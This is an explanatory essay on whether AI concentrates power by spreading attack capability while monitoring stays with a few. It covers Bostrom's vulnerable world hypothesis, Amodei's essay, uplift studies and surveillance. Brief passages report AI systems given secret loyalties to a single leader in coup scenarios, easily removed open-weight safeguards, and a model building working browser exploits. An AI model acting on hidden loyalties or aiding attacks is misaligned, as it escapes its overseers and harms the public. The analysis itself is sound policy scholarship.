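# AI spreads the power to attack while the power to monitor stays with a few

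## The argument and its parts

Writers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will spread power or concentrate it. One argument is that it does both, and that the spread causes the concentration. AI lets many more people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or growing a dangerous virus, while the means to monitor for attackers stay with a few governments and large companies. Surveillance is then the most readily available response, and whoever runs it can use it on everyone, not only attackers.

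The argument connects the fear of terrorists, which tends to make people want a stronger state, with the fear of tyrants, which tends to make them want a weaker one. If the argument is right, the threat from terrorists helps tyrants get the tools of surveillance. It depends on several factual claims, any of which could be false while the rest are true, and on a few terms that need to be defined first.

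### What AI adds for an attacker

Uplift is how much more harm someone can do with AI than with the best non-AI tools available. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming the text looks.

Researchers can't measure uplift by letting people carry out attacks, so they measure success at safer substitute tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly assigned group could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 (the kind of AI behind chatbots), with the safety filters off. Both groups worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI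 completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Those with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

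The results are quite different for computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold rise in the odds of a right answer. The gap between this result and the laboratory trial's is a good reason to speak of uplift only for a particular task, group of people and model. The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old.

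Who can use the uplift depends on how a developer distributes its model. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so that company can see users' requests and refuse them. An open-weight model is released as files containing its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone can download, run and modify it without the developer seeing what they do with it. Developers can build safeguards into open-weight models too, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes those safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of risk after release as irreversible.

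Open-weight models are months behind the best hosted ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both for hacking skill. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI keeps a running collection of such estimates. Its *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and four months for general ability in May. The two groups' estimates differ slightly, but by either one, a skill that only a few companies can offer today is likely to be on the open internet within a year. "Diffusion" here means this spread from a few leading developers to many users, including users nobody supervises.

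### What it takes to watch

Monitoring has four steps: collecting data about people, linking it, interpreting it and acting on it. Cameras, phone companies and the operators of hosted models all collect data. Linking combines one person's records, such as purchases, journeys and messages, into a single file. Interpreting means deciding what the file shows, such as whether someone ordering laboratory supplies is a student or is planning an attack. Acting ranges from refusing a request to making an arrest. These steps require data, computing power and legal access, which is the right to obtain the data and act on it.

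In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of how AI could make mass surveillance practical. The American government could probably record every conversation held in public without breaching the constitution. In this example, people's only protection until recently was that so much talk was too hard to sort through. AI could transcribe the recordings, interpret them and combine them into a picture of the loyalties of many or most citizens.

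In a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a complete surveillance system. Everybody wears a tag fitted with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software classifies what each wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of its output. That price is an assumption about future technology, not an estimate for any real system, but it suggests that money may not be the obstacle for long.

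Monitoring can fail because of a gap at any one step. An AI company can read what a user types into its hosted model, but searching the user's house is up to the police, who may never learn what the user typed. Much monitoring therefore depends on companies and states working together. Both may miss someone who runs an open-weight model at home, unless that person leaves a trace somewhere else.

### The argument, premise by premise

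With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI gives the ability to do serious harm to many small actors, meaning individuals and small groups.
2. The inputs to monitoring sit with a few states and firms.
3. Those few can therefore watch the many more readily than the many can protect themselves, which makes surveillance tempting.
4. Capacity built to find attackers can serve other ends, and it adds to the power of those who hold it.

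The conclusion is that spreading the ability to attack tends to concentrate power. "Power" here means effective control over other people, and it concentrates when fewer people or institutions hold that control and face weaker checks on it.

The usual argument that AI will empower dangerous people is that the ability and the motive to do great harm now rarely occur in the same person. Amodei argues that somebody who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, and such people seldom want to, while a disturbed loner who may want to lacks the skill. AI that guides the loner through the work step by step removes this protection.

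The claim that AI spreads the power to attack may hold for some weapons but not others. The laboratory trial found no clear sign that the models of mid-2025 spread the ability to build viruses, but hacking looks different. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

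If uplift proved small everywhere, there would be no new crowd of attackers to catch, but surveillance might well grow anyway. Bostrom points out that societies could drift into it through convenience, as companies track people to sell advertising and governments track them to prevent ordinary crime. In that case power would still concentrate, but not because the ability to attack had spread, and restricting open-weight models would do little to prevent it.

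The inputs to monitoring might also prove less concentrated than they look. In a footnote, Bostrom sketches one way to share the work. When the software flags something, it sends an anonymised video to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look. People would be under just as much observation, but those at the centre would have somewhat less of the resulting power. The reduction is limited because the citizens take over only part of the interpreting, and those at the centre still run the cameras, control the flagging software and send the police.

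Another premise is that watching is easier than protecting. This fails wherever protection is easy. If software makers can repair their products before anyone attacks them, or if the companies that make DNA to order can spot a dangerous sequence, nobody needs to watch the whole population, and the best justification for surveillance is gone. Amodei is pessimistic about protection in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while health services have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defence could keep pace given enough investment. So this premise, too, may hold for only some kinds of attack.

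The argument does not claim that surveillance works. A frightened government could build a system that misses most attackers and still hold the extra power. That would be the worst outcome, since the public would suffer the political harm and gain very little safety.

Lastly, engineers and lawmakers might be able to confine a monitoring system to its stated purpose. Bostrom discusses an approach called structured transparency, in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and decision-makers see only the information they legitimately need. If that worked, monitoring could expand without giving much more power to the people who control it. He suspects there may be no fundamental technical barrier, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it in practice. He also quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in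 people's homes that only a warrant could switch on. The authorities might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there, and hard to remove, when less scrupulous people took over.

### Where the parts come from

The parts of this argument appear in several works, and no single text states the whole. The works were written over 26 years, and the earliest has little to do with chatbots.

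In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could lead to a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had required large-scale activity. Joy argued that the new technologies would need no large facilities, so knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction, and that anything able to copy itself would multiply the damage.

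Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. He saw that checking whether everyone had done so would take inspection on an unprecedented scale, online as well as in laboratories, and that people would resist the loss of privacy. This anticipates part of the later argument, although Joy was thinking of inspecting science and industry more than the general public.

Joy's essay also reproduces a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which ordinary people keep control of their own cars and personal computers while a tiny elite controls the large systems of machines. Kaczynski attributes the elite's position to better techniques of control and the declining need for human labour, not to an ability to catch attackers.

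Bostrom linked dangerous individuals to mass surveillance. He argued that technology might make destruction so easy that the few people willing to cause it at any cost to themselves, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would devastate civilisation by default. Stopping them would require the capacity to intercept individuals or small groups before they act, which he calls preventive policing. He acknowledged that a system built for this, even one on standby, would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", and he did not say whether it would be worth having overall. In his account AI mainly helps with surveillance, by analysing video, while his main examples of easy destruction are nuclear and biological.

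Amodei's essay describes AI as helping both small groups to cause destruction and large ones to seize power. It appeared in January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) published extracts. Amodei quotes Joy at length and then covers the two dangers in separate chapters. He explains in a footnote that seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so that danger comes from the strongest actors. When attacking is much easier than defending, he adds, even weak actors can cause destruction, and the danger comes from whichever actors are most numerous.

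Near the end he writes that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, but an overreaction to it could lead "down the road to an autocratic surveillance state". The sentence leaves out the steps between the terrorism and the autocracy, which the four premises are meant to supply.

People who take the argument seriously draw three different lessons from it. The first is that broad preventive surveillance may be the only general protection against very easy mass destruction. Bostrom's paper provides the reasoning for this view. Amodei leans towards the second, that the people running the surveillance are a greater danger than the people it is meant to catch. The third comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whose "defensive acceleration" (d/acc) would speed up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more control. The choice between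 them depends on four factual questions: how far AI spreads the ability to attack, who is in a position to monitor, whether monitoring would find the attackers who matter, and whether the capacity to monitor becomes a wider power over everyone else.

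## The case for broad preventive surveillance

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks nobody has drawn one yet because of luck, since people haven't been particularly careful about what they draw and can't put a ball back. He argues for surveillance because a society would need to have it ready when it drew a black ball.

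The worry predates Bostrom's paper. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* recounts that the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords in 1945 whether a scientific society must destroy itself. Russell was thinking of war between states and wanted to abolish war. Bostrom's argument also covers individuals, who could cause such destruction even in a world at peace.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

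The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
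- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide, recognisably human range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Even well-run countries are semi-anarchic in this sense. They all forbid murder, but murders still happen. Societies survive this because a murderer rarely kills more than a few people.

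"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of the population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.

Bostrom describes several ways for a world to be vulnerable, and surveillance is central to only one. In what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Watching citizens does little to stop a government that sees an advantage in striking first with nuclear weapons, and he thinks stronger domestic control could even make such conflicts worse.

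Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might try to keep the method secret or confiscate the world's glass, but he expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would still destroy many cities. Even in his optimistic version, states end up relying on paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring after the cities have been destroyed.

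The damage a single attack can do matters as well as how easy the attack is. Bostrom describes two scenarios in which five semi-skilled people can build a weapon in a year. In "moderately easy nukes", the weapon is one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and he thinks the great majority of cities might escape destruction. In "moderately easy bio-doom", it is a germ that kills billions from a single release, and he expects civilisation to fall within a few years because only one group anywhere has to succeed. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them.

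A Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. On this scale, the loss of one city counts as moderate harm. The cheap hacking that AI now makes possible falls well short of this standard, unless attackers could use it to halve the world's economic output for a decade.

### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He bases the figure on reasoning rather than data. In a large enough population, he argues, somebody will choose almost any act, however self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. Once one attack has made the news, the idea will occur to more people.

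One in a million out of eight billion is 8,000 people. Most of them couldn't carry out an attack today, but AI might change that. Multiplying the 8,000 by the share who are able to act and by the deaths per attack gives a rough death toll. If one in a hundred were able, there would be 80 attackers. With weapons that killed a million people each, they would kill 80 million, or 1% of humanity. With weapons that killed 100 million each, they could in principle kill everyone.

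The table below takes the worst case, in which all 8,000 are able to act. It also assumes that each acts once and that no two attacks kill the same people. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world population is 1.2 billion deaths.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to reach 1.2 billion deaths | Share of the 8,000 that states would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | 98.5% |
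| 100 million | 12 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 99.99% |
| Everyone alive | 1 | 100% |

Bostrom assumes that if a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, these five levels of destructiveness are roughly equally likely. He therefore thinks that halving the number of people who want catastrophe would more plausibly reduce the danger by 5% or 10% than by half.

In every row of the table, 4,000 attackers would still be enough. Halving the number of remaining attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number of attacks needed lies between those two figures. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. Then it would fall between 4,000 and 8,000 in only about 8% of the cases in which 8,000 attackers would have been enough.

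This result depends on the assumption about likelihoods. If people knew that a particular weapon would need 5,000 users to bring down civilisation, halving the residual would be decisive. If that assumption holds, a technology that doubled the number of capable attackers from 4,000 to 8,000 would add little to the danger, while one that raised it from zero to 4,000 would add a great deal. It is therefore more important to know whether an AI model would enable mass killing by people who have no chance of it today than whether it would make existing experts somewhat faster.

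The right-hand column of the table is a problem for surveillance itself, because police who caught half of all plotters would achieve no more than a programme that halved their number. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version of the argument for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe accept that if a technology were sufficiently destructive and easy to use, a single person who evaded the network would be one too many. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a nearly perfect system much more than an ordinary one, and a government that cited it to justify somewhat more monitoring would be misusing it.

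### Why narrower measures fall short

Total surveillance is an extreme remedy, and Bostrom considers several milder ones first. He thinks most of them are useful against some threats, but that each fails against some black balls, and that nobody knows in advance which kind will come out of the urn.

Secrecy fails because other people can make the same discovery. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to explain why, and every explanation would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed its physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly.

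Controlling materials works well when a weapon needs something rare, as real nuclear weapons do, but it doesn't help when the ingredients are everywhere, like glass and batteries. Deterrence works on people who care what happens to them, but people in the apocalyptic residual don't care enough. Even certain capture would not stop someone who expected to die in the attack. More caution among scientists does almost nothing about a Type-1 vulnerability, because the danger comes from people who intend harm. Studying the risks helps only if it leads to some other measure.

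Bostrom also rejects a general halt to technological development. He considers it unrealistic and thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. He instead supports slowing particular lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective ones, such as the monitoring of disease outbreaks. He calls this differential technological development.

Some of these measures could delay the danger. A new weapon may require specialist skills and equipment for its first few years, and during that time laboratories could reduce the risk considerably by screening the people they hire. Bostrom recommends starting with such partial measures. For example, he would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. But he warns that these measures protect against only some scenarios and that the protection may not last.

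That leaves stopping people before they act. How well this would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether they look different from innocent activity. Bostrom's scenarios vary widely on these points. Five people working for a year on a germ would give the police plenty of time, although much of the work might look like ordinary laboratory research. Someone who could make a bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon would give them only a few hours, and they would have to be watching already. Surveillance therefore has to come closer to watching everyone all the time as weapons become easier to make.

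Preventive surveillance would also have to cover every country. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that refused out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that harbours terrorists. His remedy for such threats therefore includes a global authority strong enough to make every government take part.

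### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls the system of wearable "freedom tags" the High-tech Panopticon, after the prison in which a guard could see every inmate. Wearers may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them. Officers staff large monitoring stations around the clock, while other people and software check for abuse by the officers. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested.

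Such a system would bypass encryption, because the cameras would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. It would also cover people who run open-weight models at home.

His claim that the cost is less than 1% of world output is true at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but not at market exchange rates. In 2019, when the paper came out, there were about 7.7 billion people, so $140 each comes to about $1.08 trillion a year. That was about 1.2% of world output at market rates (a little under $90 trillion) and about 0.8% at purchasing power parity (more than $130 trillion). Market rates are arguably the better measure for cameras and computers, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power parity the better one for local wages.

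The difference between 0.8% and 1.2% doesn't affect the argument, but the distribution of the cost is a more serious problem. In a country that produces $1,000 per person per year, $140 is 14% of output, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system.

The price of $140 a head also assumes that software does nearly all the watching. If an officer earned $14,000 a year, one officer for every hundred people would use up the whole budget and leave nothing for the tags. Bostrom suggests that the system might even save money overall at this price, because preventing ordinary crime would let countries spend less on police, courts and prisons.

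### Building it before the crisis

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a monitoring system after a black ball appears. Waiting would mean that nobody has to live under such a system if no black ball ever appears, but a sophisticated one would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result in *Science*, and a blogger explaining a few days later how anyone could use it for mass murder. Governments might then have days or hours to act.

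He is no more hopeful that countries would quickly agree to act together. The United States and the Soviet Union both recognised the nuclear danger for decades, yet they managed only limited disarmament.

Another problem with waiting is that frightened people accept harsher measures. Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That is about the ratio implied by a policy he mentions, which would lock up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1% chance of attempting such an attack. If there were 8,000 plotters in the world, 800,000 innocent people would be in prison. He notes that tagging a long list of suspects could replace imprisoning them. He is predicting public opinion and doesn't endorse the policy.

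This leads to his most unusual argument, that building a surveillance system might lower the risk of totalitarianism. If a crisis would bring about such a system anyway, a well-intentioned project started beforehand could pre-empt a worse one built in panic. Its designers would have time to add and test safeguards, such as structured transparency.

The argument assumes that a surveillance system built early, with safeguards, would take the place of a worse one built later. The early system might instead become the foundation for the worse one, because a panicked government could remove the safeguards from an existing system much faster than it could build a new one. Bostrom concedes in a note that even a system that worked exactly as intended might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards. His paper offers no historical case in which early surveillance prevented worse surveillance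 later, so pre-emption is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

As a compromise, he suggests building the surveillance capacity but leaving most of it unused. He warns that this is "turnkey totalitarianism", but adds that the risk might be worth taking for a general defence against Type-1 threats, even if it made totalitarianism more likely overall.

### How far Bostrom takes the argument

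Bostrom's paper gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance, though readers often take it as a plea for it. He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he will barely discuss the disadvantages of surveillance because people already know them well, and he warns against reading this as a sign that they are weak. He mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone.

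He claims that the hypothesis gives one considerable reason to build up the capacity for preventive policing, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of a black ball has a much weaker reason than someone who thinks there is a 50% chance, and in either case other considerations may outweigh it.

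The argument also supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority of people strongly condemn, such as destroying a city. A government that wanted to monitor people for joining a banned party, attending a protest or buying drugs would need another justification. However, this limit applies to the argument and not to the technology, since a tag worn around the neck would record someone attending a protest as clearly as someone building a bomb.

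The argument allows some uncomfortable arrangements. Bostrom observes that, under the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose protection on everybody else in an emergency. The hypothesis doesn't require legitimacy, though legitimacy may be desirable for other reasons.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Some critics answer that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Terrorists usually have political aims that the end of civilisation would defeat, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and perhaps less competent. The best reply is that a handful of people is enough in the table's lower rows. But the objection does weaken the case in the upper rows. If the true figure is one in a billion, the residual is eight people. Each would have to kill 150 million people to devastate civilisation,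 which they could not do with city-destroying weapons. Bostrom himself says that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than are willing to hold a city's computers to ransom.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see data showing small groups becoming more destructive over time, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than a person working alone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the theoretical lethality of weapons. Sandberg found that the deadliest weapons had improved enormously, but that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

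A black ball needn't arrive as part of a trend. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, but declared that the atomic bomb would never go off. He couldn't have learned otherwise from the history of explosives, because only people who understood some very new physics could see that such a bomb was possible.

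This answer makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because if centuries without catastrophe don't count against it, it is unclear what would. Nielsen, a physicist, accepts that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all the technologies that people might ever invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and he suspects that people choose between the two largely by the intuitions of their own profession. Bostrom's reason for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, so much of the case depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

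Hanson thinks this is a poor basis for policy because he worries that extreme and unlikely scenarios mislead policymakers, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law. For every scenario that favours more government, there may be another that favours less, and it is very hard to weigh them. He also complains that Bostrom looks harder for new advantages of strong government than for new dangers. Bostrom can fairly reply that he set out to describe one neglected consideration and left the weighing to others, but a government that has to decide must still do that weighing.

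Other objections concern the phrase "if technological development continues". The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that this premise is ambiguous because it treats invention as a random draw that nobody can steer. He would have researchers map the space of possible technologies in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to car repair, which may seem hopeless to an owner who doesn't know how an engine works but is routine for a mechanic with a good mental map.

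A map of the black balls would be extremely dangerous. Bostrom notes that studying risks can increase them by revealing what is possible, and Nielsen compares the effect to folk tales in which saying a demon's name summons it. Somebody would also have to stop every laboratory in the world from using the map to develop the technologies on it, which brings back the problem of policing. Ćirković's proposal might still work where the dangerous research needs large, visible facilities.

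Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group, because oppression can create new members. His main example is fictional. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the scientist Ye Wenjie turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism might therefore produce more of the people it was meant to catch, but he doesn't estimate how large this effect would be. On Bostrom's assumptions it would have to be very large to matter, because even doubling the residual would add little to the danger. Halving it would also make little difference, so the deradicalisation that Ćirković recommends would achieve little against Type-1 threats. He accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary in a sufficiently unlucky world.

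A more promising objection is that protective technology could prevent the damage without broad surveillance. Bostrom's definitions allow for this, since a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford to prevent the unacceptable damage. Nielsen points out that a thing's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity. He thinks markets supply too little of this protection because it benefits everyone, not just those who pay for it. One remedy he suggests is taxing harmful technologies.

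Bostrom replies that protection may come too late, or never. For some technologies, attack may keep its advantage however far science advances. He thinks nuclear weapons may be one of them, since there may be no affordable way to shield a city from a bomb already inside it. His argument is strong for explosions but weaker for threats that have to spread between people or computers, because defenders have a chance to stop those on the way.

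## The case that surveillance is the greater danger

Bostrom mostly sets aside the drawbacks of mass surveillance, while Amodei treats them as part of the larger problem. He thinks AI may help terrorists kill on a huge scale, but he is probably "substantially more" worried that somebody will use it to seize power or to abuse power they already have.

People who take this view can accept nearly everything Bostrom says about dangerous technologies. They think a government able to watch everybody would do more harm than the attackers it was looking for, and might be impossible to remove.

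### Whom Amodei fears

Amodei worries about four uses of AI in particular: armies of autonomous drones, surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person, and strategic advice better than any human could give. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could break into any computer system, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He ranks the actors who might misuse such tools, starting with the most worrying:

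1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines the second most capable AI industry with an autocratic government and an existing high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI. Their laws normally stop the army and the intelligence services from acting against the population, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those laws.
3. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres. Their governments could seize the computers, although they couldn't develop leading models themselves.
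4. AI companies, including his own. They have the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Only part of this ranking supports the idea that spreading the power to attack ends up concentrating power. China built its surveillance state without any threat from individuals using AI, so removing that threat wouldn't dismantle it. The idea fits democracies better, because their laws still restrict surveillance and fear of an attack can persuade voters to relax those laws.

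Amodei's main argument is that autocrats currently depend on other people to make arrests and fire on crowds, and most people are only willing to be so inhumane. An autocrat with capable AI wouldn't face that limit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. Soldiers and police come from the population, so they may overthrow a ruler who harms it too badly, or abandon that ruler when others rebel. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units. Automation weakens both restraints and makes protest less effective.

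Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought applied similar reasoning to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI that could do their jobs would remove that need. The paper warns of AI systems built to obey a single leader, systems that somebody has given secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models.

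Human refusal has been an unreliable protection, though. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. Both men found enough people to carry out their orders. AI would therefore make the most difference to rulers whose forces were already wavering, or to elected leaders whose officials still expected to obey the law.

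### Why governments would reach for surveillance

A government that fears AI-equipped attackers can use surveillance to find them, or it can make the country harder to hurt. It will probably try surveillance first, for several reasons.

Much of the technology is already in use. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists abilities that anyone can now get from a chatbot, such as classifying texts, picking out names and mapping who knows whom, and notes that states already use them in surveillance systems. Russia's Oculus project, for example, automatically detects restricted material online and helps the authorities monitor the people who share it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares AI systems from six countries, including number-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. A government that wanted to watch for terrorists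 could often start by extending a system it already had.

Surveillance also has uses between attacks. Number-plate readers help the police find stolen cars, so a police force can justify buying them even if there is never a terrorist attack. A warehouse of masks, by contrast, looks like a waste of money until there is a pandemic. Some other defences do have everyday uses, since repairing software also keeps out ordinary thieves, and cleaner indoor air would presumably mean fewer colds.

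The cost is falling as well. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic reduction in the money and labour that large-scale surveillance requires.

Finally, a single authority can order surveillance, as when an interior ministry decides to install more cameras, while protecting a society usually takes the cooperation of many organisations. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and Amodei reports that on some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by not running filters, and an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't run them. Amodei concludes that voluntary action by individual companies can't solve this problem.

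Some writers doubt that governments will act quickly enough to dominate in this way. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* describes a default future in which slow governments fragment or shrink to a few core tasks, and private organisations take over much of the rest, including security against the misuse of AI. It cites the airport as an example of a miniature surveillance state that people opt into.

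*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor", where the state has enough power to keep order but not enough to crush liberty. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) could push a society out of this corridor, either towards a "despotic Leviathan", a state with greatly enhanced surveillance and control, or towards an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses legitimacy as AI makes groups outside it more powerful.

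A weak state wouldn't necessarily mean less surveillance, because employers, landlords and shops could insist on checks like those at airports. People who dislike airport security can take the train, but they could hardly avoid every employer, landlord and shop that did the same.

### How monitoring turns into power

A government gains little from knowing things about people if it can't act on that knowledge, and strong courts may stop it from acting on most of what it knows. But knowledge can become control in several ways, some of which involve no obvious abuse.

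Surveillance can help a government find opponents before they organise. A movement is at its weakest when a few people who barely know each other are deciding whether to meet. Sania and colleagues describe how predictive policing, which uses data to forecast who will cause trouble, can identify dissenters at that stage. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that surveillance makes both repression and co-optation (buying off potential opponents) cheaper and more precise. Suppose a government knows which fifty people hold a movement together. It can arrest ten, find good jobs for the other forty and leave everybody else alone, and most of the public may never hear about it.

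Files also give their owner leverage over individuals. A judge who is hiding an affair, or a newspaper editor who has cheated on her taxes, may become cautious without being threatened, just from suspecting that a file exists. Where laws are so broad that nearly everyone has broken one, the government can choose whom to prosecute. Blackmail used to require someone to follow the target around, but a system that records everyone will already have a file on anyone its owner later wants to pressure.

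Automated monitoring also reduces the number of people who could tell a journalist or refuse to take part. The price Bostrom assumes for his complete surveillance system would cover hardly any staff, so a system the world could afford would have very few people in a position to object.

Finally, surveillance can weaken the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that are supposed to keep a government in check. They rely partly on finding out what the government has done, and if an intelligence agency holds the records, they have to ask the agency. A judge who approves a search sees the evidence the agency chose to show. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for checks that exist as procedures but that nobody meaningfully enforces. Phone records may reveal a reporter's source before the story appears, and a governing party that could read private messages would know its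 rivals' plans.

### Whether a surveillance state would last

The danger from surveillance depends a great deal on whether it would make autocracies last longer. Caplan thought in 2008 that it probably wouldn't. Totalitarian states were already extremely stable as long as their leaders believed in the system, and after Stalin the Soviet authorities could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. These states changed when leaders came to power who didn't want to continue in the old way, such as Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union and Deng Xiaoping in China. The main threat to such a regime is therefore a secret sceptic who rises through the party, and surveillance wouldn't reveal doubts he keeps to himself.

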